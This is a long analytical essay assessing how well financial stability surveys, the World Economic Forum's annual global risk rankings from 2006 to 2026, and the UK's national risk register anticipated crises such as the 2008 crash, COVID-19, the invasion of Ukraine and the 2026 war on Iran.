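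In the autumn 2018 round of the Bank of England's survey, 67% of respondents thought the chance of a high-impact event in the UK financial system in the short term was high or very high, up from 24% six months before (*Systemic Risk Survey Results*, 2018). Brexit, then due in March 2019, probably explains much of the jump. No such event came within the following year. The rush for cash came after about 17 months, so the survey could count as a correct warning if "short term" is taken to extend that far.

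The November 2018 report, which contains the useful chapter on pension funds, also carries several warnings that have held up less well. Bank staff compared the market for leveraged loans (loans to heavily indebted companies) with US sub-prime mortgages before 2008. The leveraged loan market was twice the size, at $2.2 trillion against $1.1 trillion, and growing about as fast, at around 15% a year. Staff also listed differences, such as far less use of short-term funding, and those seem to have mattered more. Leveraged loans lost value in March 2020 but caused no banking crisis, though central banks were propping up credit markets by then, so this was not a clean test of the warning. Staff also worried about Italian government borrowing costs, which fell back in 2019. They warned that a sharp slowdown would make China's debts much harder to sustain. That was partly right, since China's property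 developers started to default in 2021, but the losses have not shaken the UK financial system.

None of these warnings is an embarrassing mistake on its own, because a central bank has to warn of dangers that may never happen. But the Bank rated the pension-fund danger as less serious than several of the others. It called the risks from global debt "material" and the risk from margin calls on pension funds "limited". A reader in 2018 who ranked the dangers by the Bank's adjectives would have put margin calls, which later led to an emergency rescue, near the bottom.

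Cyberattacks were on the Federal Reserve's list of risks in spring 2022 and still on it in autumn 2026. No attack has yet disabled the financial system, but the warning has no date, so it can't be proved wrong.

### After the war on Iran

The war that began in February 2026 is the most recent test. The reports of late 2025 identified the vulnerabilities better than the survey had identified the trigger. Bank of England officials were worried about hedge funds that borrow heavily to trade gilts, according to City AM's *Growing threats to UK financial stability*, and the Federal Reserve listed a further rise in long-term interest rates as one of three near-term risks.

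Both warnings have partly come true. By November 2026, government bond yields in several advanced economies were near their highest in two decades. The Bank of England reported that hedge funds cutting their borrowing had added to a sell-off in French government bonds. It had described the same mechanism, but in a different country. The effects elsewhere were limited, and gilt trading stayed within its normal range. The Federal Reserve had expected long-term rates to rise because investors would want extra compensation for holding long bonds. In the UK, at least, rates rose mainly because higher energy prices led investors to expect higher central bank rates.

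The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes the euro area economy as resilient so far and attributes part of that resilience to releases from petroleum reserves. Banks and markets have therefore faced a smaller shock than the closure of the strait might have caused, so their good performance is weaker evidence for the reassurances than it looks.

The Federal Reserve's November 2026 report showed hedge fund leverage still at its highest since the data began in 2013 (Hong Kong Economic Journal, 2026). In the survey for that report, 87% of contacts named AI as a risk, up from 50% in the spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). Another 52% named a fall in the prices of risky assets, and 48% named higher long-term rates. The survey's 18-month horizon ends in the spring of 2028.

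## The World Economic Forum's risk survey, 2006 to 2026

The World Economic Forum's survey is much larger than the New York Fed's and covers wars, epidemics and ecosystem collapse as well as dangers to the financial system. The Forum has published its assessment every January since 2006, so readers can check it against two decades of events. It did well on the fall in house prices that led to the 2008 crisis. For most later crises, the danger rose in the ranking after the crisis had begun.

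### The respondents and the question

For *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum received answers from 1,564 people between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It kept 1,302, dropping people who took less than two minutes, answered only the questions about themselves, or seemed to have answered twice. Of these 1,302, 38% worked in business, 24% in universities, 13% in civil society, and about 10% each in government and international organisations. About 37% lived in Europe and 19% in North America. The respondents come from the Forum's own network, so the results don't show what experts in general think. Nobody is an expert on all 33 risks, but the Forum weights every answer equally, so an ecologist's view of asset bubbles counts as much as a banker's.

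The Forum defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's output, population or natural resources. For the two-year and ten-year lists, it asks respondents to estimate each risk's "likely impact (severity)", without making clear whether they should consider how probable the event is. A nuclear war would be about as severe as anything on the list, yet "biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards" came 28th over two years, behind pollution (9th) and crime (23rd). Many respondents apparently marked it down for being unlikely. The score therefore mixes likelihood and harm in proportions that vary from person to person, and later events can't show that either part was wrong.

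### From percentages to scores

The Forum used to estimate risks much more precisely. It did not rank risks in 2006, but the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2007* (2007), produced with partners including the bank Citigroup and the reinsurer Swiss Re, placed 23 risks on a grid. Each risk got one of five likelihood bands, from below 1% to above 20% over ten years, and one of five cost bands, from $2–10 billion to more than $1 trillion. The Forum and its partners also estimated deaths for 16 of the risks. They rarely had enough data to use insurers' methods, so they relied mostly on expert opinion. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2009* (2009) used the same bands for 36 risks.

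Those were proper forecasts. Anyone could have waited until 2017 and counted how many of the risks in the 10–20% band had happened.

The Forum then replaced its small expert group with a survey. By 2013 it was polling over 1,000 experts, according to *World Economic Forum report offers view of global risks* (2013), an account of that year's edition by IRIN, a United Nations news service. Respondents scored likelihood and impact separately, but the likelihood scores ranked the risks without giving probabilities. The 2021 edition was the last with separate ratings, and the Forum has since ranked risks by severity alone. These changes made the answers harder to check, even though the number of respondents grew.

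### One risk under several names

Comparing the surveys over many years is also difficult because the list of risks keeps changing. According to *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (2018), a study of how the Forum's risks affect one another, around 20 risks were dropped or merged into others between 2013 and 2017.

Illicit trade moved from the geopolitical group to the economic one. In 2006 the technological risks included nanotechnology, electromagnetic fields and "pervasive computing", none of which has its own entry today. Pollution entered the list in 2009, when it covered air pollution and tiny particles in paint and cosmetics. Its definition later expanded to include oil spills and radioactive contamination.

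The Forum's own staff have had trouble following a risk through these changes. In *9 years of the Global Risks report* (2015), the Forum's media director, Oliver Cann, wrote that geopolitical conflict had reached the top five by impact only once, in 2011. He apparently didn't count the label "interstate and civil wars", which ranked third by impact in 2007.

The way the survey divides risks into categories can even change which one comes first. In the vote for 2026, geoeconomic confrontation came first with 18%, ahead of armed conflict with 14%. If the Forum had listed tariffs and sanctions separately and the 18% had split evenly between them, each would have had 9%, and armed conflict would have come first without any change in respondents' opinions.

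### Ranks before and after four crises

| Crisis | Rank before it | Rank in a later edition |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis of 2007–08 | January 2007: asset price collapse in the top five by both likelihood and impact | January 2009: first by both |
| COVID-19 | January 2020: infectious diseases tenth by impact, outside the top ten by likelihood | January 2021: first by impact, fourth by likelihood |
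| Invasion of Ukraine | January 2022: interstate conflict outside the top ten over two years | January 2023: still outside it |
| Inflation of 2021–23 | January 2021: price instability among the dangers three to five years away | January 2023: cost-of-living crisis first over two years |

The Forum's best result is its first, a January 2007 note on asset prices. It reported that house prices had doubled in real terms over ten years in most rich countries, that they were at record multiples of income, and that many experts feared a major correction. Three months later the IMF was still telling its members that global risks had declined. The World Economic Forum's *How have global risks evolved?* (2015), by Catherine Bolgar, a writer for Zurich Insurance, places the warning half a year before sub-prime delinquencies accelerated. That is a little generous, because many sub-prime borrowers were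 already in arrears when the note appeared.

Space Daily's *Risk To World Economy Rises From Climate And Disease* reports that the Forum put the likelihood of an asset price collapse at the lower end of the 10–20% band over ten years, or little more than 1% a year. The risk's place in the top five sounds more alarming than that figure, though both described the same judgement. The Forum rated an oil price shock and a "hard landing" for China's economy as more likely. The oil shock occurred, with prices reaching $145 a barrel in July 2008, but China's growth did not fall below 6%, the Forum's definition of a hard landing, in the ten years the forecast covered.

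For severity, the Forum chose its top band, more than $1 trillion. Bolgar cites a US Treasury figure of $19.2 trillion for the wealth American households lost. The band was correct, but because it had no upper limit, it would also have been correct for a crisis a tenth of the size. The Forum's note discussed the effects on spending, growth and other asset prices but did not mention banks. The same edition called the short-term outlook for the world economy good, based on a Citigroup forecast of 3.8% growth in 2008. Citigroup needed a government rescue in November 2008, and the world economy shrank in 2009.

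### COVID-19

The Forum's list included pandemics or infectious diseases in every edition from 2006 to 2020. The 2007 edition also contained a pandemic scenario, in which reports of a new virus emerge in Asia in January. Neighbouring countries close their borders before anyone understands the disease. Airlines ground flights, the oil price crashes, a hedge fund fails and markets run short of cash. "Infodemics" of false information spread faster than the virus. A million people have died by November, a partly effective vaccine arrives the following January, and countries argue over who should get it first.

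The scenario is very close to what happened in 2020, including the recorded death toll, which passed one million that September. Its main error was the ending, in which life returns to normal about eighteen months after the first reports. At that point in the real pandemic, the Delta variant was spreading and millions more people were still to die.

The ranking was less accurate than the scenario. Pandemics ranked fourth by impact in 2007, when bird flu was in the news, stayed in the top five in 2008, and dropped out in 2009. Infectious diseases ranked second by impact in January 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, but by January 2020 they had slipped to tenth and were not among the ten likeliest risks. Respondents had answered the 2020 survey in the autumn of 2019, before anyone knew of the new virus. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* page summarizes the 2020 edition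 mainly in terms of economic stagnation and climate change, though that edition's chapter on health systems warned that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic or pandemic.

A year later, infectious diseases ranked first by impact. In both the 2025 and 2026 editions, they ranked 27th over a two-year horizon. The scales differ between these editions, so the exact numbers aren't comparable, but the actual chance of a new pandemic can't have changed nearly this much. It depends on things that change slowly, such as contact between people and animals, travel, and laboratory safety. The rank rose after bird flu, Ebola and COVID-19 and fell as each receded.

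### Ukraine and inflation

The Forum published its 2022 edition on 11 January, when Russia had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine's border. The edition's four themes were the climate transition, cybersecurity, migration and outer space. Extreme weather ranked first among risks over a two-year horizon, and interstate conflict was outside the top ten.

Respondents had answered by mid-October 2021, before most of the public warnings about an invasion. The timing helps excuse them, but it also shows that the method is poorly suited to fast-moving dangers, because the answers are three months old on the day of publication and fifteen months old when the next edition replaces them. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) shows geoeconomic confrontation ninth on the longer-term list in 2022. Western governments imposed sweeping sanctions on Russia within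 days of the invasion, so respondents had identified the danger but expected it years too late.

The 2023 ranking is stranger because it left interstate conflict out of the top ten risks for the next two years, even though the largest war in Europe since 1945 had begun eleven months earlier. Sudan's civil war began in April 2023 and the war in Gaza that October. The World Economic Forum (2025) compared its new findings with that two-year outlook and acknowledged that respondents had overlooked armed conflict.

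Respondents also misjudged when inflation would arrive. In January 2021 they expected price instability to become a serious threat in three to five years. US inflation reached 5% that May and 7% by December, when price instability was still not in the two-year top ten. The cost-of-living crisis ranked first in January 2023, after US inflation had peaked, and inflation ranked 29th in the 2025 edition.

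Samir Saran, president of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, saw a similar pattern across the whole archive. At the Forum's 2025 meeting in Davos, he described a "slightly optimistic skew" in how respondents rated economic risks (Shine and Atkinson, 2025, *How have the world's risks changed in the past 20 years*).

### Do the ranks lead or follow?

The World Economic Forum reviewed its own record in its *Global Risks Report 2025* and gave two examples relevant to whether risks move in the rankings before or after events.

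The first is armed conflict, which rose from 24th to 7th on the ten-year list between 2010 and 2011. The Syrian civil war, which began in March 2011, can't have caused the rise, though the Forum suggested it was "perhaps in part" the reason. The 2011 edition came out in January, and respondents had answered earlier still.

The jump of 17 places is weak evidence of whether respondents foresaw Syria, because the Forum was changing both its list of risks and how it collected opinions. The World Economic Forum (2010) had separate entries for instability in Iraq and in Afghanistan, the wars most on people's minds at the time. The 2011 list had a single broad entry, "geopolitical conflict", so worries previously spread over several entries could now be counted under one.

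The Forum's explanations for armed conflict's rise in the ranking in 2014–15 fit the dates. Its review cites the escalation in Syria, and Shine and Atkinson add the fighting in eastern Ukraine. They say openly that armed conflict climbs the ranking when wars are under way. In the January 2014 edition, two months before Russia annexed Crimea, no geopolitical conflict was in the top five by impact. In January 2015, interstate conflict was ranked the most likely risk.

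The second example is asset bubbles. They ranked at the top during and just after the financial crisis, then fell sharply as the economy recovered. In the survey's 2013 edition, more than four years after Lehman Brothers failed, respondents still rated a major systemic financial failure at the top, and none followed. Bubbles grow during recoveries, when prices are rising and lenders feel safe. If respondents were tracking the danger rather than remembering the last crash, their worry should have grown as the calm went on. The BIS had made this point about calm periods in 2007.

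The 2026 edition provides a cleaner test because it compares two consecutive surveys that used the same scale. Every environmental risk received a lower two-year severity score than the year before, although extreme weather, pollution and biodiversity loss had not all become less dangerous in twelve months. The Forum says respondents gave other dangers higher priority, which is probably correct. But respondents scored each risk separately from 1 to 7, so they could have raised their scores for trade wars without lowering their scores for floods. The scores seem to measure how much attention a danger is getting at least as much as how bad it is.

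Exceptions include house prices in 2007 and fiscal crises, which entered the top five in January 2009, more than a year before Greece needed its first bailout. Governments were already borrowing heavily to rescue their banks by then, so the risk was fairly easy to foresee, but the warning came early enough to be useful. The 2007 entry with nearly the same name was about a different risk, the cost of ageing populations.

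### A study of the 2006–2024 editions

The preprint *Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases* compares the likelihoods given in the whole series of Forum reports up to 2024 with a record of historical shocks. It finds a consistent mismatch between the two in most categories of risk and describes the reports' predictive capacity as low.

This agrees with the crisis-by-crisis check above, which adds some support because the two methods are so different. But any comparison of this kind has problems that should limit how much readers rely on it.

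One problem is the horizon, because a ten-year likelihood rating can be judged only after the ten years are up. Of the editions that ranked risks, only those from 2007 to 2014 had complete windows by the end of 2023. These eight windows overlap heavily, and all include 2014 to 2016, so they provide closer to two independent tests than eight. Checking the rankings against shocks in the following year or two gives more tests, but respondents were rating likelihood over ten years. From 2022 onwards, there are no separate likelihood ratings to compare.

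The record of shocks is another difficulty. In *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025), Delannoy, Nyström and Rocha point out that such records under-report events and have gaps in their estimates of harm, particularly for poorer countries. If recording improves, shocks will appear to become more common even when they haven't, and a ranking that stayed constant would look wrong. Some of the Forum's risks, such as societal polarisation and biodiversity loss, aren't events, so a researcher has to decide what would count as one happening.

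*Supervised Learning of the Global Risk Network Activation from Media Event Reports*, which compares the Forum's network of risks with events reported in the media between 2000 and 2014, notes that risk events mostly happen locally and have regional effects. The Forum, however, asks about harm to a significant share of the world. A count of national floods and coups measures something different, so it could disagree with the Forum's ratings even if those ratings were good.

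The preprint also objects that the Forum treats global risks as matters for regulation and not as openings for "systemic transformation", and it calls the Forum's outlook business-centred. These criticisms concern the reports' purpose, so a reader can reject them and still accept the result on shocks. The preprint also reports that the text of the editions gives more weight to economic concerns than the survey answers do. Since respondents were late to flag inflation, the report writers' extra attention to the economy may have corrected an error.

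### "Never intended as a crystal ball"

Bolgar used that phrase for the annual report in her 2015 article, and the Forum still takes the same position. It writes in the preface to the 2026 edition that the report "does not offer predictions". A ranking can be useful without being a forecast, for instance by getting people from different fields to think about dangers together. The 2007 pandemic scenario would have been a good exercise for governments.

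But the defence doesn't fit the survey. The Forum asked respondents to pick the risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026", which is a request for a prediction. The Forum also claims credit when its predictions come true. Bolgar ends the same article by calling the respondents' consensus an "uncanny canary in the coalmine", and the Forum wrote in its 2025 review that the invasion of Ukraine and the wars in the Middle East and Sudan had "unfortunately" validated earlier worries about conflict. Events that contradict the ranking can therefore count against it.

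Of the successes Bolgar chose, asset prices, the oil price and fiscal crises are real ones. Floods, which ranked high in 2011, are a weaker one because, as she acknowledges, they happen somewhere every year. She also counts the breakdown of critical information infrastructure, which the Forum rated the most likely risk of 2007, three years before the public learned of the Stuxnet virus. But Stuxnet was a targeted attack on centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, and no country's information infrastructure broke down. To her credit, she also includes a failure, the Chinese hard landing.

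She also had a large pool to choose from, since eight editions with two top fives each make 80 entries, many of them repeats.

Warnings about misinformation are harder to judge. The 2007 scenario showed good foresight in describing "infodemics", a word the World Health Organization used in February 2020. Misinformation and disinformation topped the two-year list in 2024 and 2025. The Forum defines the risk as false information that shifts public opinion "in a significant way" towards distrust in facts and authority. That definition has no threshold or date, so nobody can say whether the crisis that respondents expected has happened.

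### Weeks before the war on Iran

The 2026 edition, published on 14 January, ranked geoeconomic confrontation as the top risk for the year and state-based armed conflict second, about 50 votes behind. The war on Iran began about six weeks later, on 28 February. On a quick reading, this looks like a clear success for the Forum, since its top two risks were both geopolitical.

Armed conflict was already in the ranking, however. It fell from first in the 2025 edition to second in the 2026 edition, and from third to fifth on the two-year list. Respondents lowered it shortly before the danger grew, so the 2025 ranking would have been a better forecast.

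The armed conflict entry is also very broad. It covers civil wars, proxy wars, coups and terrorism, and the appendix to the 2026 edition adds guerrilla warfare, genocide and assassinations. Wars in Ukraine and Sudan were under way when respondents answered, and Israel and Iran had fought for twelve days in June 2025. Armed conflict would have been a correct answer for 2026 even without the war on Iran. Geoeconomic confrontation has the same weakness. It rose from ninth to first on the two-year list after a year of new US tariffs, and there are tariffs and sanctions every year.

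Narrower entries give a better idea of what respondents expected. The closest match on the Forum's list to the loss of oil through the Strait of Hormuz is disruption to a "systemically important supply chain", an entry whose definition mentions energy. It got 1% of the votes for 2026, about 13 people, and ranked 19th over the two-year horizon. Inflation, which an oil shock tends to raise, ranked 21st.

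The Forum also surveys over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies, who choose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. Between March and June 2025, executives in Iran chose inflation, recession, a burst asset bubble, debt and crime. Armed conflict was not in the top five there or in the United States, Iraq, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman or the United Arab Emirates. Among the Gulf states, only Qatar's executives included it, in fourth place. It came first in Ukraine, Poland and Latvia. The Forum's partner for the survey in Iran was the country's chamber of commerce, and people there may have been reluctant to name war on its questionnaire, but that wouldn't explain the answers from the other countries.

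Respondents to the main survey deserve some credit for their general pessimism. Half of them expected the next two years to be turbulent or stormy, 14 percentage points more than a year earlier, and nearly two-thirds expected this of geopolitics in particular. This outlook moved in the right direction before the event, while the rank of armed conflict did not. A finance minister or an oil importer could have learned from it to expect trouble, but not where the trouble would come from or what to buy in advance.

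## The UK risk register and the COVID-19 pandemic

The officials who write the UK's risk register have to be more specific than the World Economic Forum, because hospitals, councils and police forces use the register to plan. From 2005 until just before COVID-19, they ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. They also had an entry for new infectious diseases, based on outbreaks of two earlier coronaviruses, which allowed for 200 deaths in the last edition before the pandemic.

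### How officials make the register

According to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into COVID-19, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, compiled the first confidential risk assessment in 2005. It published the first register, based on the confidential assessment, in 2008. In 2019 it merged the assessment with a separate one on national security threats. The merged assessment contained about 120 risks, according to notes to *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (November 2021), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

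Each risk has a lead department. The health department leads on human diseases, for example, and the environment department on foot and mouth. The lead department's staff consult scientists and industry, write a reasonable worst-case scenario, and score how likely and how harmful it would be. The Cabinet Office described the scoring in its *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017), the last public edition before COVID-19. To be included, a risk needed at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years and enough expected harm. Experts scored likelihood from 1 to 5, and each step up meant roughly ten times the probability. For terrorism and other deliberate attacks, they instead scored "plausibility", based on the attackers' intentions and abilities and the vulnerability of their targets. They scored deaths, casualties, disruption, economic damage and psychological harm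 from 0 to 5 each and combined these into one impact score.

Planners depend more on the next step, which the *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (Cabinet Office, 2019) illustrates with made-up numbers. If the worst-case flood would injure 1,000 people, the worst terrorist attack 400 and the worst industrial accident 200, planners prepare to treat 1,000 people, whatever the cause. One plan can then serve many emergencies, including some that nobody listed.

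The drawback is that only the largest scenario for each consequence determines the planning figure. In 2019, pandemic influenza set the figure for deaths in a prolonged emergency at 820,000, so an error in the entry for a disease expected to kill 200 did not change that figure. Anyone who looked only at the planning figures would have thought the UK was planning for something far worse than COVID-19.

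### Two entries for infectious disease

The inquiry has published the health department's full influenza entry from 2019, *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024). Officials imagined a virus as deadly as that of 1918. They assumed half of the 65.6 million people in the UK would fall ill and 2.5% of those would die, or 820,000 people. There had been four influenza pandemics in a hundred years, one this deadly, so they put the chance at 1–2% a year.

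That seems reasonable on so little data, but officials did not always present it clearly. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his briefing gave a 3% yearly chance of a pandemic next to a worst case of 750,000 deaths. The 3% was for a pandemic of any severity, but a new minister could easily have read it as the chance of 750,000 deaths.

The likelihood score also changed for a reason unrelated to the danger. The department scored pandemic influenza 4 out of 5 for likelihood in its 2016 entry (*Disease*, 2023), but 3 in 2019, because the Cabinet Office had shortened the horizon from five years to two. At 2% a year, the chance of a pandemic is about 10% over five years but only 4% over two, and the boundary between the two scores was 5%. The department explained this in its notes, but anyone who saw only the matrix would have thought the risk had fallen shortly before COVID-19.

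For new diseases, officials started from a single outbreak. In 2015 a traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus that people mostly catch from camels or in hospitals, to South Korea, where 186 people fell ill and 38 died. In its *Risk assessment template* (2018), a draft for the 2019 assessment, the Department of Health assumed 200 cases and 40–70 deaths. It expected no school closures and a cost of £6.9 billion, much of it from lost tourism. The final version had 2,000 cases and 200 deaths, the same as in the 2014 assessment.

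The table compares the two entries. The likelihoods come from chapter 1 of the 2015 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, and the confidential figures come from Hallett.

| | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood over five years, 2015 register | 1 in 20 to 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 20 |
| Deaths, 2016 confidential assessment | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
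| Deaths, 2017 register | 20,000–750,000 | Up to 100 |
| Deaths, 2019 confidential assessment | 820,000 | 200 |
| People ill, 2019 confidential assessment | 32.8 million | 2,000 |

The highest death toll for emerging diseases in the 2017 public register was below the lowest figure in the confidential 2016 range.

The peer who opened a House of Lords debate in January 2023 said COVID-19 had by then killed 211,000 people in the UK (Parallel Parliament, 2023). This was about a thousand times the 2019 figure for emerging diseases and about a quarter of the figure for influenza.

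But the two figures were not comparable. Officials left all countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because they could not predict how well these would work. In the emerging disease scenario, they assumed that infection control and contact tracing would stop the outbreak. So 820,000 was roughly the death toll if nothing worked, and 200 was the toll if the response succeeded. Nobody wrote a scenario for a new virus that was not influenza and that the health service failed to contain.

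Several witnesses and government departments told the inquiry that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. Hallett rejected this, because SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012 had already shown what coronaviruses could do. Officials had also written in the department's own draft that a new airborne disease might spread continuously from person to person. The 1 in 20,000 threshold gave them no reason to exclude a pandemic of a new airborne virus unless they thought it less likely than once in 100,000 years. They left it out because they used one scenario to represent each group of risks. Experts throughout the Western world also regarded influenza as the greatest danger, and Hallett accepted that it was rational to have both scenarios, as long as officials did not exclude other possibilities.

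Whether the register anticipated COVID-19 therefore depends on which label is used for the crisis, as it did with the New York Fed's contacts and the oil shock of 2026. "Pandemic" had been at the top of the list for fifteen years. The list also included a new coronavirus, but its severity estimate was off by a factor of a thousand. It is fairer to judge the register by what a planner who took it seriously would have had ready in January 2020.

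### What planners had ready

The UK had a stockpile of influenza antivirals, which do not work against coronaviruses, and a contract to buy influenza vaccine once a pandemic began. It also had protective equipment for medical staff and plans for large numbers of deaths, surges in hospital patients and staff absences, which would help in any severe pandemic. A government spokesperson, quoted by The Canary, claimed that preparations for influenza had "prevented the NHS from being overwhelmed". This is hard to check, because lockdowns reduced the number of patients and hospitals coped partly by postponing other treatment.

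The plans lacked a way to stop the disease from spreading. Influenza leaves little time for contact tracing because people fall ill one to three days after infection, and by then their contacts may already be infecting others. People with COVID-19 fall ill after about five days, so tracing had a better chance, but the UK had no testing and tracing system that it could expand to the size of a pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, covered just influenza, and the government virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. According to Civil Service World's *Government was not prepared enough for Covid pandemic, NAO finds*, the government also lacked detailed plans for shielding medically vulnerable people, supporting jobs, and coping with disruption to schools.

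Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in the risk assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS, which would be the basis for dealing with any future outbreak. Hallett's team asked for the plan but received only two interim plans, from 2003 and 2014, which public health agencies had written for their own part in a response. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. The officials' claim is worse than a bad estimate, because anyone inside the department could have checked it.

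In February 2020, officials were still using influenza as their reference point. *Influenza vs COVID planning assumptions, 10 February 2020* (2020), a paper for the government's scientific advisers, compares the worst-case influenza scenario with early estimates for the new virus. In a later report, Hallett called February 2020 a "lost month". She found that ministers had relied partly on "misleading assurances" that the country was prepared, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. Even after the pandemic had begun, the director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat told a Lords committee that other governments regarded the UK's risk assessment as a "gold standard".

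### What the exercises recommended

The UK government rehearsed for an influenza pandemic in Exercise Winter Willow in 2007 and Exercise Cygnus in 2016. The *Exercise Cygnus Report* describes a scenario set in the seventh week of a pandemic, affecting up to half the population and possibly causing 200,000–400,000 excess deaths. A vaccine had been ordered but was not yet available. The national plan divided the response into five phases: detection, assessment, treatment, escalation and recovery. Cygnus covered only treatment and escalation, so it did not test how participants would detect the virus or try to contain the first cases.

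Even the recommendations for influenza had limited effect. The auditors found that both exercises had shown a need for better coordination but that the government had not acted on the warnings, according to City AM's *Government 'did not act on warnings' from pre-Covid pandemic simulations, says audit*. After Cygnus, officials advised considering whether staff could work from home. Leaders GB's *UK government was unprepared for Covid, National Audit Office report concludes* lists this among the lessons the auditors thought the government had missed.

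A smaller exercise in 2016, called Alice, simulated an outbreak of MERS in England. Officials were asked to compare quarantine with self-isolation for people who had been in contact with a patient. This was the lesson most relevant to 2020, although the exercise only covered an outbreak on the scale of a hospital, and officials expected MERS to kill a few hundred people at most.

### What the reviewers found

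Four bodies have examined the system. The Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the assessment's method. The Academy reported in September 2021 and later published the lessons as *Building resilience*. The National Audit Office and the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), both reported within the next three months. Hallett heard evidence from 68 witnesses and reported in July 2024. The four reviews largely agree, but they are not all independent, because Hallett relied heavily on the Academy's review.

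Hallett's first criticism is that officials relied too much on a single scenario. The Academy had recommended writing a range of scenarios for each risk. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, replied that writing several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that her staff "did not realistically have the capacity".

That defence is weakened by the extra scenarios officials did write. The influenza entry had three variations, one of which contains an apparently unnoticed arithmetic error. It gives 65,600 deaths in a moderate pandemic, but a death rate of 0.2% among the stated 21.3 million people ill would give about 43,000. The draft entry on emerging diseases also had three variations: one on Ebola, one on mosquito-borne infections, and one covering HIV, drug-resistant gonorrhoea and variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease. Officials could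 have used one of these for a fast-spreading airborne virus instead.

The more important criticism is that officials planned to cope with a pandemic rather than prevent one. Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, made this point about the whole assessment in October 2013, when he wrote to the prime minister that officials used it fairly well for handling emergencies but only "variably to drive decisions about prevention and mitigation". He raised it twice more in 2014. In 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment agreed that supporting prevention was admirable but worried that this would make the document less agile.

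Hancock told the inquiry that planning to handle illness without trying to stop it was a failure of "doctrine". Sir Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, agreed only in part, because a country also needs a plan for when containment fails. If Hancock is right, adding a coronavirus pandemic to the risk register would not have changed much. Under the same doctrine, planners would probably have arranged more mortuary space and hospital beds but still not mass testing.

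Officials also overlooked the harm that the response could do. Because they had not considered lockdowns in advance, nobody had estimated what one would cost. In April 2022 a new government board on pandemics called this a significant gap and noted that output had fallen by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown. Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, had pointed out in July 2019 that the assessment did not properly show how one risk could amplify another. Hammond agreed to explore this, but the pandemic began before that happened. The reviewers also found little attention to people made vulnerable by poverty or poor health, and little connection between the listed risks and what the country could do about them.

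The Academy and Hallett both wanted likelihood to count for less in deciding what to prepare for. This makes most sense as a rule for the few emergencies that could kill hundreds of thousands of people, where even a rough estimate of a 1% chance a year justifies some preparation. Taken literally, it would leave officials with no way to choose between catastrophes, and they can't prepare fully for all of them. The National Audit Office addressed that choice more directly. It wanted the government to decide how much of each catastrophic risk it was willing to accept, which would at least make ministers responsible for the gaps in preparation.

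In UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, the Lords committee called the system inflexible, centralised and opaque. The emerging disease entry supports the criticism that it was opaque. The public register included the estimate of "up to 100" deaths but not the assumption of successful containment behind it, which an epidemiologist might have challenged.

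In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the Cabinet Office agreed with the "spirit" of the committee's report.

### Other emergencies since 2008

One pandemic is too little evidence to judge the whole register, so the table compares eight other emergencies with what officials had written beforehand in the public register or the confidential assessment.

| Emergency | Entry beforehand | What happened |
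|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 2009 | Influenza pandemic, the highest risk | Fewer than 500 UK deaths |
| Volcanic ash from Iceland, 2010 | None | Most UK flights stopped for about six days |
| Floods, winter 2015–16 | Inland flooding, 1 in 200 to 1 in 20 over five years | 17,600 properties flooded, about £1.6 billion of damage |
| Grenfell Tower fire, 2017 | No separate entry for a major fire | 72 deaths |
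| Collapse of Carillion, a government contractor, 2018 | None | Disruption to public services and building projects |
| Nerve agent attack in Salisbury, 2018 | Small-scale chemical attack, including assassination | A former Russian spy poisoned, and a bystander killed later |
| Heat, summer 2022 | Up to 2,000 excess deaths | About 3,000 deaths in England |
| CrowdStrike software failure, 2024 | No entry for an IT failure on this scale | Computers crashed worldwide, disrupting flights and doctors' surgeries |

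These are prominent cases rather than a random sample, so the even split between listed and unlisted emergencies does not show the register's overall hit rate. In these cases, officials listed dangers with a long record, such as floods, heat and influenza, and tended to miss those without one. They seem to have known this weakness, since they wrote in the 2019 assessment that they had more confidence in probabilities for risks with a long and reliable history.

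After failing to anticipate a crisis, officials usually added an entry for it. The 2015 register has two entries for volcanic eruptions, and the 2019 assessment added major fires and the collapse of a big government contractor. This is sensible, but it means new entries often describe the last emergency.

The severity estimates were wrong in both directions. Swine flu, the most recent pandemic when the 2017 register was published, killed fewer people than the register's range of 20,000–750,000 deaths. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2010) kept pandemics as the highest risk after swine flu on the grounds that one mild outbreak did not make the next less dangerous, a judgement that has proved sound. Heat deaths in 2022 exceeded the reasonable worst case, although they were spread over five hot spells and officials may have been estimating deaths from a single one.

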